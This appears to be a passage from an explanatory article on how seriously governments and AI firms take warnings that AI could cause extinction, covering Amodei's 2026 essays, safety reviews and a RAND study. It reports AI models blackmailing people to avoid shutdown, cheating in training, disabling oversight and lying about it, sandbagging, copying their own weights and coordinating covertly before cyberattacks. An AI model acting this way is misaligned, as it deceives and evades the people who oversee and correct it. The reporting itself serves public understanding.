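# How seriously policymakers and industry take the claim that mismanaged AI could cause human extinction

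## What the claim says and how to tell whether it is taken seriously

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement about artificial intelligence (AI). The *Statement on AI Risk* begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It made news because of who signed it. The signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI, also signed, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer, two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI, Bill Gates, professors at Chinese universities and a US congressman, Ted Lieu. Meta's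 leaders did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed the statement. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told him that it was deliberately short so that people who disagreed about the dangers and the remedies could all sign it. It therefore gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, and it proposes no policy. Because it requires nothing of its signatories, it was easier to sign than a letter from two months earlier requesting a six-month pause in training the largest models. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed that letter, but few people at the leading laboratories did.

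The worry is much older than today's AI companies. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning within the decade. The Associated Press recalled both in ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), after people inside the industry raised the alarm again in September 2026. AI companies now usually claim, roughly, that AI is a dual-use technology that could set civilisation back or end humanity if people mismanage it, but nearly every term in that claim has more than one meaning.

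### Dual use

A dual-use technology has both beneficial or civilian uses and harmful or military ones. Uranium enrichment is the standard nuclear example. Centrifuges that raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 to about 5 per cent make fuel for power stations, and the same machines, run for longer, can take it to the 90 per cent or so that a bomb designer wants. In biology, a laboratory that learns to grow and alter a virus in order to make a vaccine also learns some of what it would need to make the virus more dangerous. (Export law gives "dual-use" a narrower sense, a category of goods that may need a licence.)

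In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give examples of how useful AI capabilities can also be misused. A system that writes working software can help to write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers might help an attacker plan. Hassabis called AI "obviously dual purpose" in February 2025. The campaign group ControlAI has collected this remark and many others by industry leaders.

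The comparison with uranium is limited because a good part of the extinction claim concerns harm that nobody intends. Enriched uranium does nothing until somebody decides to use it, so "dual-use" describes intentional harm.

### Three kinds of mismanagement

The simplest proposed route to extinction is misuse, in which someone sets out to do harm and AI makes it easier, for instance by guiding an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because the developers' own tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help of this sort. They add that it is hard to judge how far physical obstacles, such as getting materials, would still stop such a person.

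People could lose control of AI without anyone intending harm. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They say this requires a system that is able to undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and has been given the access to do so. The tendency is the hardest of these to picture, but small experiments help. Researchers trained one agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes another agent, which its developers rewarded for points in a racing game. It drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. In both cases, training produced a goal that the designers did not intend. People who argue that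 AI could cause extinction add that a far more capable system with a wrong goal would have reason to resist being switched off, since it could not achieve that goal while off, and that people might not be able to overpower it.

How close current AI systems are to loss of control, in the sense above, keeps changing. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that the systems lacked the capabilities needed for it. In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing, although some observers noted that people had disabled some of the guardrails, as ABC News reported. Such an episode counts as loss of control only if people cannot regain command of the system.

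A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors, which then do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965, and it matters to the argument because it would give people less time to notice and correct a wrong goal.

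The remaining failure is a race in which competitive pressure leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety even when they can see the danger. A company that spends an extra six months on testing may lose customers to one that does not, and a government may fear losing ground to a rival state. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, spoke of company heads in an "arms race" and called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let them gamble with everyone's lives, according to Fortune (2026). A race adds to the danger indirectly, by making misuse and loss of control more likely. No single company can end it by behaving well, so the people who fear it most tend to ask for rules that bind everybody.

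Other writers categorise the risks differently. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) has a fourth heading for organisational risks, by which it means accidents at careless institutions. A later comparison of such schemes, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), concludes that the choice of categories is "fairly subjective". The number of categories matters little as long as it is clear which failure a given law or company policy would prevent. For example, a filter that blocks questions about pathogens would not stop a system from evading its operators.

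### Extinction, catastrophe and setback

Human extinction is the death of every human being, whereas a catastrophe leaves survivors. The US Congress made this distinction in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The U.S. Code now defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide (quoted in Pielke, *Global Existential Risks*). Philosophers usually define "existential" more broadly, to include any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Unlike the American statute, their definition covers a world in which people live on under machines that they can never again overrule.

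The difference between catastrophe and extinction affects what counts as evidence. A disease that killed most of the world's population would be the worst event in history, but it would still leave people alive on remote islands and in isolated settlements. Evidence that AI could help someone make such a disease therefore supports a claim about catastrophe, but a claim about extinction needs further argument.

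"Setback" is the loosest of the words and has two separate meanings. In one, a disaster destroys gains that people have already made, such as cities, institutions and working knowledge. In the other, an accident of moderate size frightens the public and governments into halting a useful technology, and people lose its future benefits. Nuclear power is the familiar precedent, since Germany decided to close all its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and shut the last of them in 2023. Bengio and colleagues mean something like this when they write that misuse and malfunctions can "erode trust and impede adoption". A company that warns of a setback in this second sense is worried about its market as well as the public, and may want safety measures for commercial reasons.

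A p(doom) is, informally, a person's estimated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster, and people use the term for different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some mean literal extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. It lists figures as high as 99.99 per cent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The better-known estimates also refer to different outcomes. In quotations gathered by ControlAI, Musk gave a 20 per cent chance of "annihilation" in February 2025, while Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent, from October 2023, was for something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which people might survive. Hinton, who calls all such figures wild guesses, has offered 10 to 20 per cent, but in June 2024 he said that his own view was above 50 per cent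 and that he held back from saying so because others thought the risk smaller.

In June 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", but he was optimistic because a high risk would lead humanity to unite against it. A p(doom) estimate may therefore describe the danger either before or after people respond to it, and few people who quote one specify which.

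### Five signs of seriousness

Policymakers, according to the Brookings commentary of July 2025, were inclined to dismiss fears of extinction as "overblown and speculative". But what politicians and executives say is weak evidence of what they believe, whether they are dismissing a danger or proclaiming it. It helps to look at what they do, in rising order of what it costs them:

1. **Words.** The institution's leaders say in public that the risk is real.
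2. **Official documents.** It writes the risk into a strategy, a risk assessment or a published policy, where others can check its conduct against the text.
3. **Binding rules.** It makes, or accepts, duties that somebody else can enforce.
4. **Money and staff.** It pays for work on the risk, year after year.
5. **Sacrifice.** It gives up something it wants, such as revenue, a lead over a rival or a military advantage, because of the risk.

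Asteroid impacts are a good test case, since few people doubt that a large one could cause extinction and the American budgets are public. In an Act of December 2005, which Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018) reproduces, Congress both found that near-Earth objects pose "a serious and credible threat to humankind" and instructed NASA to catalogue 90 per cent of those at least 140 metres across within 15 years. Official documents have followed, including an assessment for the US government by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation RAND. The assessment, which resulted from the 2022 Act on catastrophic risk, considers asteroids alongside AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

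The Act set a binding rule, but funding came slowly, and without it the rule achieved rather little. In 2010 the National Research Council found that neither Congress nor the administration had sought or provided funds to complete the survey (Clark, 2010, *More funding needed to meet asteroid detection mandate*). For five years after the Act, NASA spent under $4 million a year on the search, less than its headquarters staff spent on travel (Dreier, 2019, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*). Spending rose to $20.4 million in 2012, $40.5 million in 2014 and about $150 million in 2019. By January 2019 astronomers had found only 40 per cent of the objects, and NASA missed the 2020 deadline.

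The case for looking for asteroids was no stronger in 2010 than in 2005, and Dreier, who works for the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, thinks spending grew for political reasons. The White House had decided to send astronauts to an asteroid and needed to find a suitable one. Later, Congress began paying for a test of asteroid deflection before NASA had formally proposed it, probably because the Maryland laboratory that would run the mission had no other planetary project coming up. If he is right, much of the growth in spending is weak evidence of how much anyone feared an impact. The same doubt applies to any AI safety spending that would also improve a product or help an army.

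The commitment has since become steadier. NASA (2025) requested $304.2 million for planetary defence in fiscal 2026, most of it for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for dangerous asteroids. Congress gave the telescope $300 million, more than the $266.3 million requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) reported that a committee bill for fiscal 2027 allots it $283.7 million to keep the launch on schedule.

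Evidence of sacrifice is harder to find. Bloomberg Government's *NASA Plans Cuts, Delay for Mission to Find Dangerous Asteroids* reports that the Biden administration tried to cut and delay the telescope in 2022, when the legal deadline had already passed. The White House's request for fiscal 2026 kept the telescope while proposing to cancel two missions to Venus and cut NASA's science budget to $3.9 billion, a little over half of what Congress then enacted. This shows that the White House ranked asteroids above Venus, but it wasn't giving anything up for the telescope, because it wanted those cuts anyway.

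People may describe a programme in terms of extinction when the institution running it is working to prevent a lesser catastrophe. Congress ordered NASA in 1998 to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects a kilometre or more across, the class that includes the dinosaur-killer, and NASA did so, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s New NEO Mission Will Substantially Reduce Time to Find Hazardous Asteroids*. The effort now goes mainly into finding 140-metre objects, which could devastate a region but would probably not wipe out a species. With AI, it is therefore worth checking whether a law or budget is meant to prevent extinction or a lesser catastrophe, since an institution can take the latter very seriously without addressing the former.

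The scale needs two adjustments before it can be applied to AI, the first of which is for probability. Large impacts are very rare, so NASA's $300 million a year may be a serious response to them. An executive who puts the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster from his own industry at 10 to 25 per cent would have to do far more than NASA to count as taking the risk seriously.

The second is for the race between companies. A company that believes the warning may carry on because it expects less careful rivals to take its place if it stops, so a failure to stop does not prove disbelief. But the race does not explain a refusal to spend heavily on safety, or opposition to rules that would slow every competitor equally, so those are better tests of whether a company in a race takes the warning seriously.

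## The case for the warning, as AI developers make it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued the developers' case in four essays published in 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) asks what a national security adviser should make of a new country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and working at ten times human speed. The people represent copies of an AI model, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought in January that such AI might be only a year or two away, though it could also take considerably longer.

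AI developers who make the case argue that AI capability is rising fast and may rise faster still, because AI now does much of the work of building AI. Nobody has a proven method for making AI systems reliably share human aims, a problem called alignment. A company that slows down to work on it falls behind companies that don't. They conclude that humans could lose control of AI or, if humans keep control, that AI could give more people the ability to kill millions.

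### Fast progress, and AI that builds AI

Amodei's confidence about the speed of AI progress comes from the scaling laws, the observation that AI models get predictably better at nearly every measurable cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training. He and his co-founders were among the first to document them. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models, which could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier, now did most of the programming at the big AI companies.

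AI models are also completing longer tasks, measured by how long the work would take a skilled person. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could manage tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks of 12 hours. That is an eightfold rise, or a doubling every four months. Another year at the same rate would bring tasks of 96 hours, a little over two working weeks, and Anthropic expected models to take on weeks of work in 2027 if the trend held. Amodei accepts that progress might not continue at this rate, but he gives weight to the scaling laws having held for a decade.

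Recursive self-improvement would make such extrapolations too cautious. In January Amodei wrote that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models, and that within a year or two one generation might build the next without human help. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic said in June that Claude contributed more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, and that its engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. According to Semafor, the company said Claude also proposed research directions.

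These are a company's figures about its own product, and they measure only the amount of code. A laboratory could merge eight times as much code without learning eight times as much about how to build a better model. By September, though, Amodei was claiming in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI itself had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

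### Why developers distrust their own training

Developers train a model on an enormous quantity of human writing, reward the behaviour they want, and then test the result. They cannot program its aims directly. Amodei compares the process to growing something rather than building it.

Amodei rejects two simple views of what training produces. The first is that a trained machine, like a robot vacuum cleaner, has no source of dangerous impulses. He thinks the evidence has refuted this, because developers have already seen models deceive, cheat and blackmail. The second view, long held among the people who fear AI most, starts from the fact that power is useful for almost any goal. A model that learns to write apps, prove theorems and design drugs may learn, as a general lesson, to acquire power, and once it is capable enough it will take power from people. Amodei objects that those who think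 this inevitable treat a loose argument about incentives as a proof. He says they also assume that a model pursues one goal single-mindedly, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models absorb a range of humanlike personas from human writing.

His own position is more modest. He thinks models pick up odd behaviours for many reasons, and that some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent and some will be destructive. A behaviour that was all three could threaten humanity if the model were capable enough. For example, a model might absorb the plots of science-fiction stories in which machines rebel, or push a moral idea so far that it decides people deserve extermination for how they treat animals. He doesn't predict that either of these in particular will happen.

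Some of Amodei's evidence comes from experiments on Claude. When Anthropic's researchers gave it training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, Claude deceived and undermined the employees who gave it instructions. When researchers told it that it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled its shutdown, and models from the other major developers often did the same. In another experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat in training environments where cheating was possible. It cheated anyway, then began to behave destructively in other ways. In Amodei's reading, it acted as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by inviting Claude to cheat instead, explaining that this would help them understand the environments. This odd remedy supports Amodei's claim that nobody can predict from first principles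 how these systems will behave.

Critics reply that the researchers entrapped the model by building situations in which bad behaviour was the logical response. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used Anthropic's real training environments. This is a good answer to the charge that the experiments were artificial. It shows that a serious fault can arise by accident, but it does not show how often this happens or whether the fault would last in a much more capable model.

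Tests before release may miss such faults, because a model that behaves well only when tested would pass. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise during some of Anthropic's tests that it was being tested. When Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, altered a model's internal state so that it would mistake a test for real use, the model behaved worse. Amodei also does not expect good AI systems to hold bad ones in check, because companies train their models in similar ways and the models may fail in similar ways as a result.

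### Weapons that only experts could make

Misuse would be a danger even if alignment worked perfectly, since an obedient model may obey someone who intends harm. Amodei argues that hardly anyone with the training to release a plague wants to, because such people tend to be disciplined and have careers to lose. The loner who would like to kill strangers usually lacks the skill, but a model that could coach him through the work over weeks or months would make up for that. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, and the company released Claude Opus 4 and later models with stronger protections.

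Amodei says the best objection is that people able to carry out such an attack may not want to, because it would take months to prepare, they might catch the disease, and it is hard to target particular victims. He calls this "very flimsy protection", since it takes only one person with the motive. He thinks an attack probably won't happen as soon as many people are able to carry one out, but that the risk is serious across millions of people and a few years. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed attempts to use Claude to create bioweapons, as Brewster (2026) reported in *'Dario is right'*. These attempts show that some people do have the motive, although not that they were close to making a weapon.

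He says a major attack could kill millions of people or more, which would be a catastrophe but not extinction. He also describes a biological danger that could cause extinction, which is mirror life, or organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary living things. There may be nothing on Earth that can break them down, and in the worst case they could crowd out all other life. He says the science is very uncertain, and that only an AI far more capable than any that existed in January could greatly speed up their creation.

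Amodei is probably more worried about governments and other powerful actors than about people acting alone. He most fears that the Chinese Communist Party could use drone swarms and total surveillance to make its rule permanent and extend it abroad. This could count as an existential catastrophe in the philosophers' broad sense, even if everyone survived. The fear also conflicts with his other worries, because it gives democracies a reason to build AI quickly.

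### What competition does to caution

Anthropic runs a filter that detects and blocks output related to biological weapons. Amodei writes that the filter accounts for close to 5 per cent of the total cost of running some models. A rival without the filter saves that money, and in January nothing required companies to have one. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each company gains by dropping a precaution that all of them might prefer everyone to keep. Amodei wants legislation for this reason, and because he doubts that the least careful companies will restrain themselves.

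He also uses competition to explain why people who think AI might kill everyone keep building it. He says that if one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and authoritarian governments might end up with the most powerful systems. This belief suits AI companies, though it may still be true.

### The premise that carries the most weight

The claim about extinction depends almost entirely on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, even fast progress and fierce competition would produce very powerful machines that do what their owners want. People would still have to fear terrorism and tyranny, but mostly not the death of everyone. If alignment is hard but progress is slow, people would have decades to work on the problem, so the speed of progress determines how urgent the danger is.

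Alignment is also where Amodei admits the most doubt. He writes that nobody knows for sure whether AI acting on its own will be a serious problem, and he rejects the claim that things will go wrong by default. He is optimistic that developers can manage the danger by training models on a written statement of values, examining the models' internal workings and publishing the faults they find, with laws to make less careful companies do their part.

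He says less about how losing control could lead to extinction. He argues that his country of geniuses would have a good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, even without bodies, because it could use robots and vehicles or act through people who had never met it. But a system that had taken over might have no reason to kill everyone, and his examples of motives for killing people only illustrate what could happen. A reader could accept his whole argument up to the loss of control and still expect a permanent disaster that people survive.

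### How Amodei came round to slowing down

In January Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and nobody could make them stop. He did see a path to "slight moderation", in which democracies could deny their rivals advanced chips and the machines that make them, gain a lead of a few years, and use some of that lead to build AI more carefully. He thought much stronger action might eventually be right, but only if there were stronger evidence of imminent and concrete danger.

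By June he thought some of this evidence had arrived. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had convinced him that frontier models posed real risks to cybersecurity. Until then he had mostly asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices and incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he asked for mandatory independent tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for a government power to block a model's release. He modelled this on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. He did not yet think the danger called for nuclear-style rules. But he added that the most powerful AI might soon look less like an aeroplane and more like weaponisable nuclear material, "a threat to humanity" and not just to public safety, and that this might justify tougher rules.

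The same month, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Semafor reported this as a call for a slowdown, though Anthropic had only endorsed having the option. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, made the same distinction on CNN, saying that he had a gas pedal and no brake pedal, and that "surely at some point in the future we might want that option", as Quartz reported.

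In July 2026 OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to use, which raised alarm across the industry. That same month, more than 1,200 laboratory staff signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. This was a considerable change from 2023, when few people at the leading laboratories signed a letter asking for a six-month pause, though the new request was milder. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who also signed, said that he and most signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown from the pace AI would otherwise reach, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, along with another commentator who liked the idea but did not know how to bring about a slowdown or measure a speed limit.

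By early September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, supported the idea. He wrote that he believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. In *Pacing consensus*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) quoted him on 6 September as evidence that the industry was coming to agree.

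### The week of 8 to 12 September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and posted his reasons on X. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He said that this was not a marketing stunt, and that many executives and senior researchers used more sensible-sounding words with the press than in private. Coxon was speaking for himself, but his colleagues could confirm or deny his claim about what they believed.

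Two Anthropic employees confirmed what Coxon had said, Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on how people can supervise AI more capable than themselves, wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within a few years. He added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

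The developers' warning was about future AI, not the models in use at the time. Axios stressed that nobody was calling AI an imminent high-level threat, and that the fear was about what would happen once AI could improve itself.

Hubinger's figure is more precise than most because it specifies both an outcome (the death of all humans) and a period (ten years). Coxon and Marks gave no number. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", but did not define what would count. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a 10 per cent p(doom) can be shorthand in a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas almost nobody outside would accept such odds from an aircraft. Engineers can count past aircraft accidents, but nobody has a record of superintelligent systems, so Hubinger's figure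 rests on expert judgement rather than measurement.

Amodei later argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI and how well societies govern it, and that the right choices can make it very small. He objected to the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee on Wednesday 9 September. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and in that case "most people could die". Although he was now a director, he wrote in the first person singular. Someone could agree with him and still think disaster unlikely if they expect better alignment to arrive in time. "Most people" also implies survivors, so his warning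 was less severe than Hubinger's.

On Saturday 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that companies must slow down how fast they improve their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons, the speed-up he attributed to AI building AI and the breach of Hugging Face. He thought a more capable group of AI agents, as badly misaligned as those in the July incident, could do catastrophic damage, and he worried that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. He put the potential cost in the hundreds of billions of dollars and expected the scale of damage to grow from there. A disaster of that size would be enormous but still very far from extinction.

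Amodei's plan began with embedded evaluators. Specialists from outside organisations such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, would have access similar to that of employees and would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way. Anthropic committed to this immediately and unilaterally. Amodei also wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need government help to do so, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. He also wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, observed that no laboratory had committed to unilateral measures like this before, but thought the measures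 modest.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so, but this did not mean halting training. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of the time for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them. He believed that even an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

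Sam Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier", and said that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*. Brewster also reported Elon Musk's reply, "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, now chair of Google DeepMind, joined them, according to Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed too, but Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, had dissented two days before Amodei's essay appeared, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Musk gave a personal opinion and did not commit his company to anything. Amodei and Altman committed their companies to letting evaluators in, but not to slowing down.

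Since January, Amodei had stopped believing that substantially slowing down was hopeless, though his views had perhaps changed less than the headlines suggested. He had already wanted democracies to use part of their lead to proceed more cautiously, and he had said that stronger evidence would justify stronger action. In September he still insisted that the United States should keep its lead.

He also continued to reject a pause, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* at the end of November. But he said that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, as well as risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a managed pace at the frontier.

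Some people who share Amodei's fear think this is far too little. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, replied on 1 December with *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States was serious about an agreement. Much of the dispute is about how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks a year or two of extra work could greatly reduce the danger, but Lifland doubts that anyone is that close to knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence.

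## What independent assessments of catastrophic risk support

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long it will take to solve alignment, and neither has a measurement that would settle it. Amodei also runs a company that sells AI. Scientists, forecasters and a security research institute have made their own assessments, which support a good part of the developers' warning. They consider AI-assisted attacks a real and growing danger, and they find that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI. Their assessments give much less support to the idea that AI will probably kill everyone soon.

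### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned a regular scientific review of what advanced AI can do and what could go wrong. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Governments nominated some of the advisers, but the writers had the final say over the text. The review's chair, Yoshua Bengio, had already signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so he did not start out neutral. The contributors also include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who have argued publicly against predictions of imminent superintelligence.

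Bengio and colleagues divide the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers crime and fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, and loss of control. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI even when it works as intended, and include job losses and damage to people's ability to think and choose for themselves. They discuss extinction under loss of control, one of the report's eight risks.

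Unlike the UN climate panel's reports, the assessment does not grade its evidence on a formal scale, but it explains where the evidence is strong and where it is thin. The evidence is strongest for harms already happening. Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. For dangers that depend on future AI, the evidence comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

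Loss of control belongs to this weaker group. To escape human control for good, an AI system would need to plan over long periods, deceive people, recognise tests, evade monitoring and avoid being shut down, with several of these abilities working at once outside the laboratory. Researchers have seen crude versions of most of these abilities. When told to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. Some models scored lower on ability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In one study, researchers presented a model with code and weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) as its own, and the model copied them to a new server.

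Models could not reliably complete key steps of real self-replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Agents failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. When models did misbehave, they usually failed in basic ways or were caught. The risk also depends heavily on where people use AI. A system that can create new cloud servers has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if both use similar models.

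Some experts think human extinction from AI is plausible. Others think it implausible, either because AI will never gain the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace most of the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. They give no probability, and conclude that there is still too little evidence to tell whether the abilities and tendencies of today's systems would grow into loss of control.

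Their evidence stops in December 2025, and some of it is out of date. They wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In May 2026 the testing organisation METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80 per cent success rate on tasks that take a person 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

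The breaches of July 2026 also came later. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had communicated and cooperated with one another before they attacked Hugging Face. In September, Bengio told the UN Security Council that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their assigned tasks and had tried to avoid detection (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

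These incidents undercut the February report's reassurance that such behaviour had appeared only in rudimentary forms in laboratory settings, but they do not meet its definition of loss of control. Cheating on a task is also far from trying to take power, although a more capable agent that cheated in the same way could do much more damage.

That July, a panel of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly in 2025 reached similar conclusions. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that the gap between AI's capabilities and people's ability to manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It gave no probability for these outcomes, and its executive summary does not mention extinction. The two reviews are not fully independent, because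 Bengio co-chairs the panel and at least two other members advised him on the Safety Report.

### RAND's attempt to work out how AI could kill everyone

Neither review works through how a loss of control would lead to the death of every human. A RAND team did so in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed, and tried to disprove it. They examined only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

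Even if an AI launched all of the 12,000 or so nuclear warheads that nine countries hold, the result would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive and might rebuild. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly, and the fallout could not cover all the world's usable farmland. Explosions over the places with the most to burn would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

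Engineered diseases were more worrying. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone infected, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to infect them anyway or kill them another way.

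The last scenario was deliberate geoengineering. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable, whereas people could survive ordinary global warming, even if AI sped it up, by moving as far as the poles. Industry could produce that much gas, since people already make a greater weight of plastic each year, but an AI would have to organise the production without international monitors noticing.

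The hypothesis therefore survived for nuclear weapons but not clearly for the other two. Vermeer writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone, but that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would have to:

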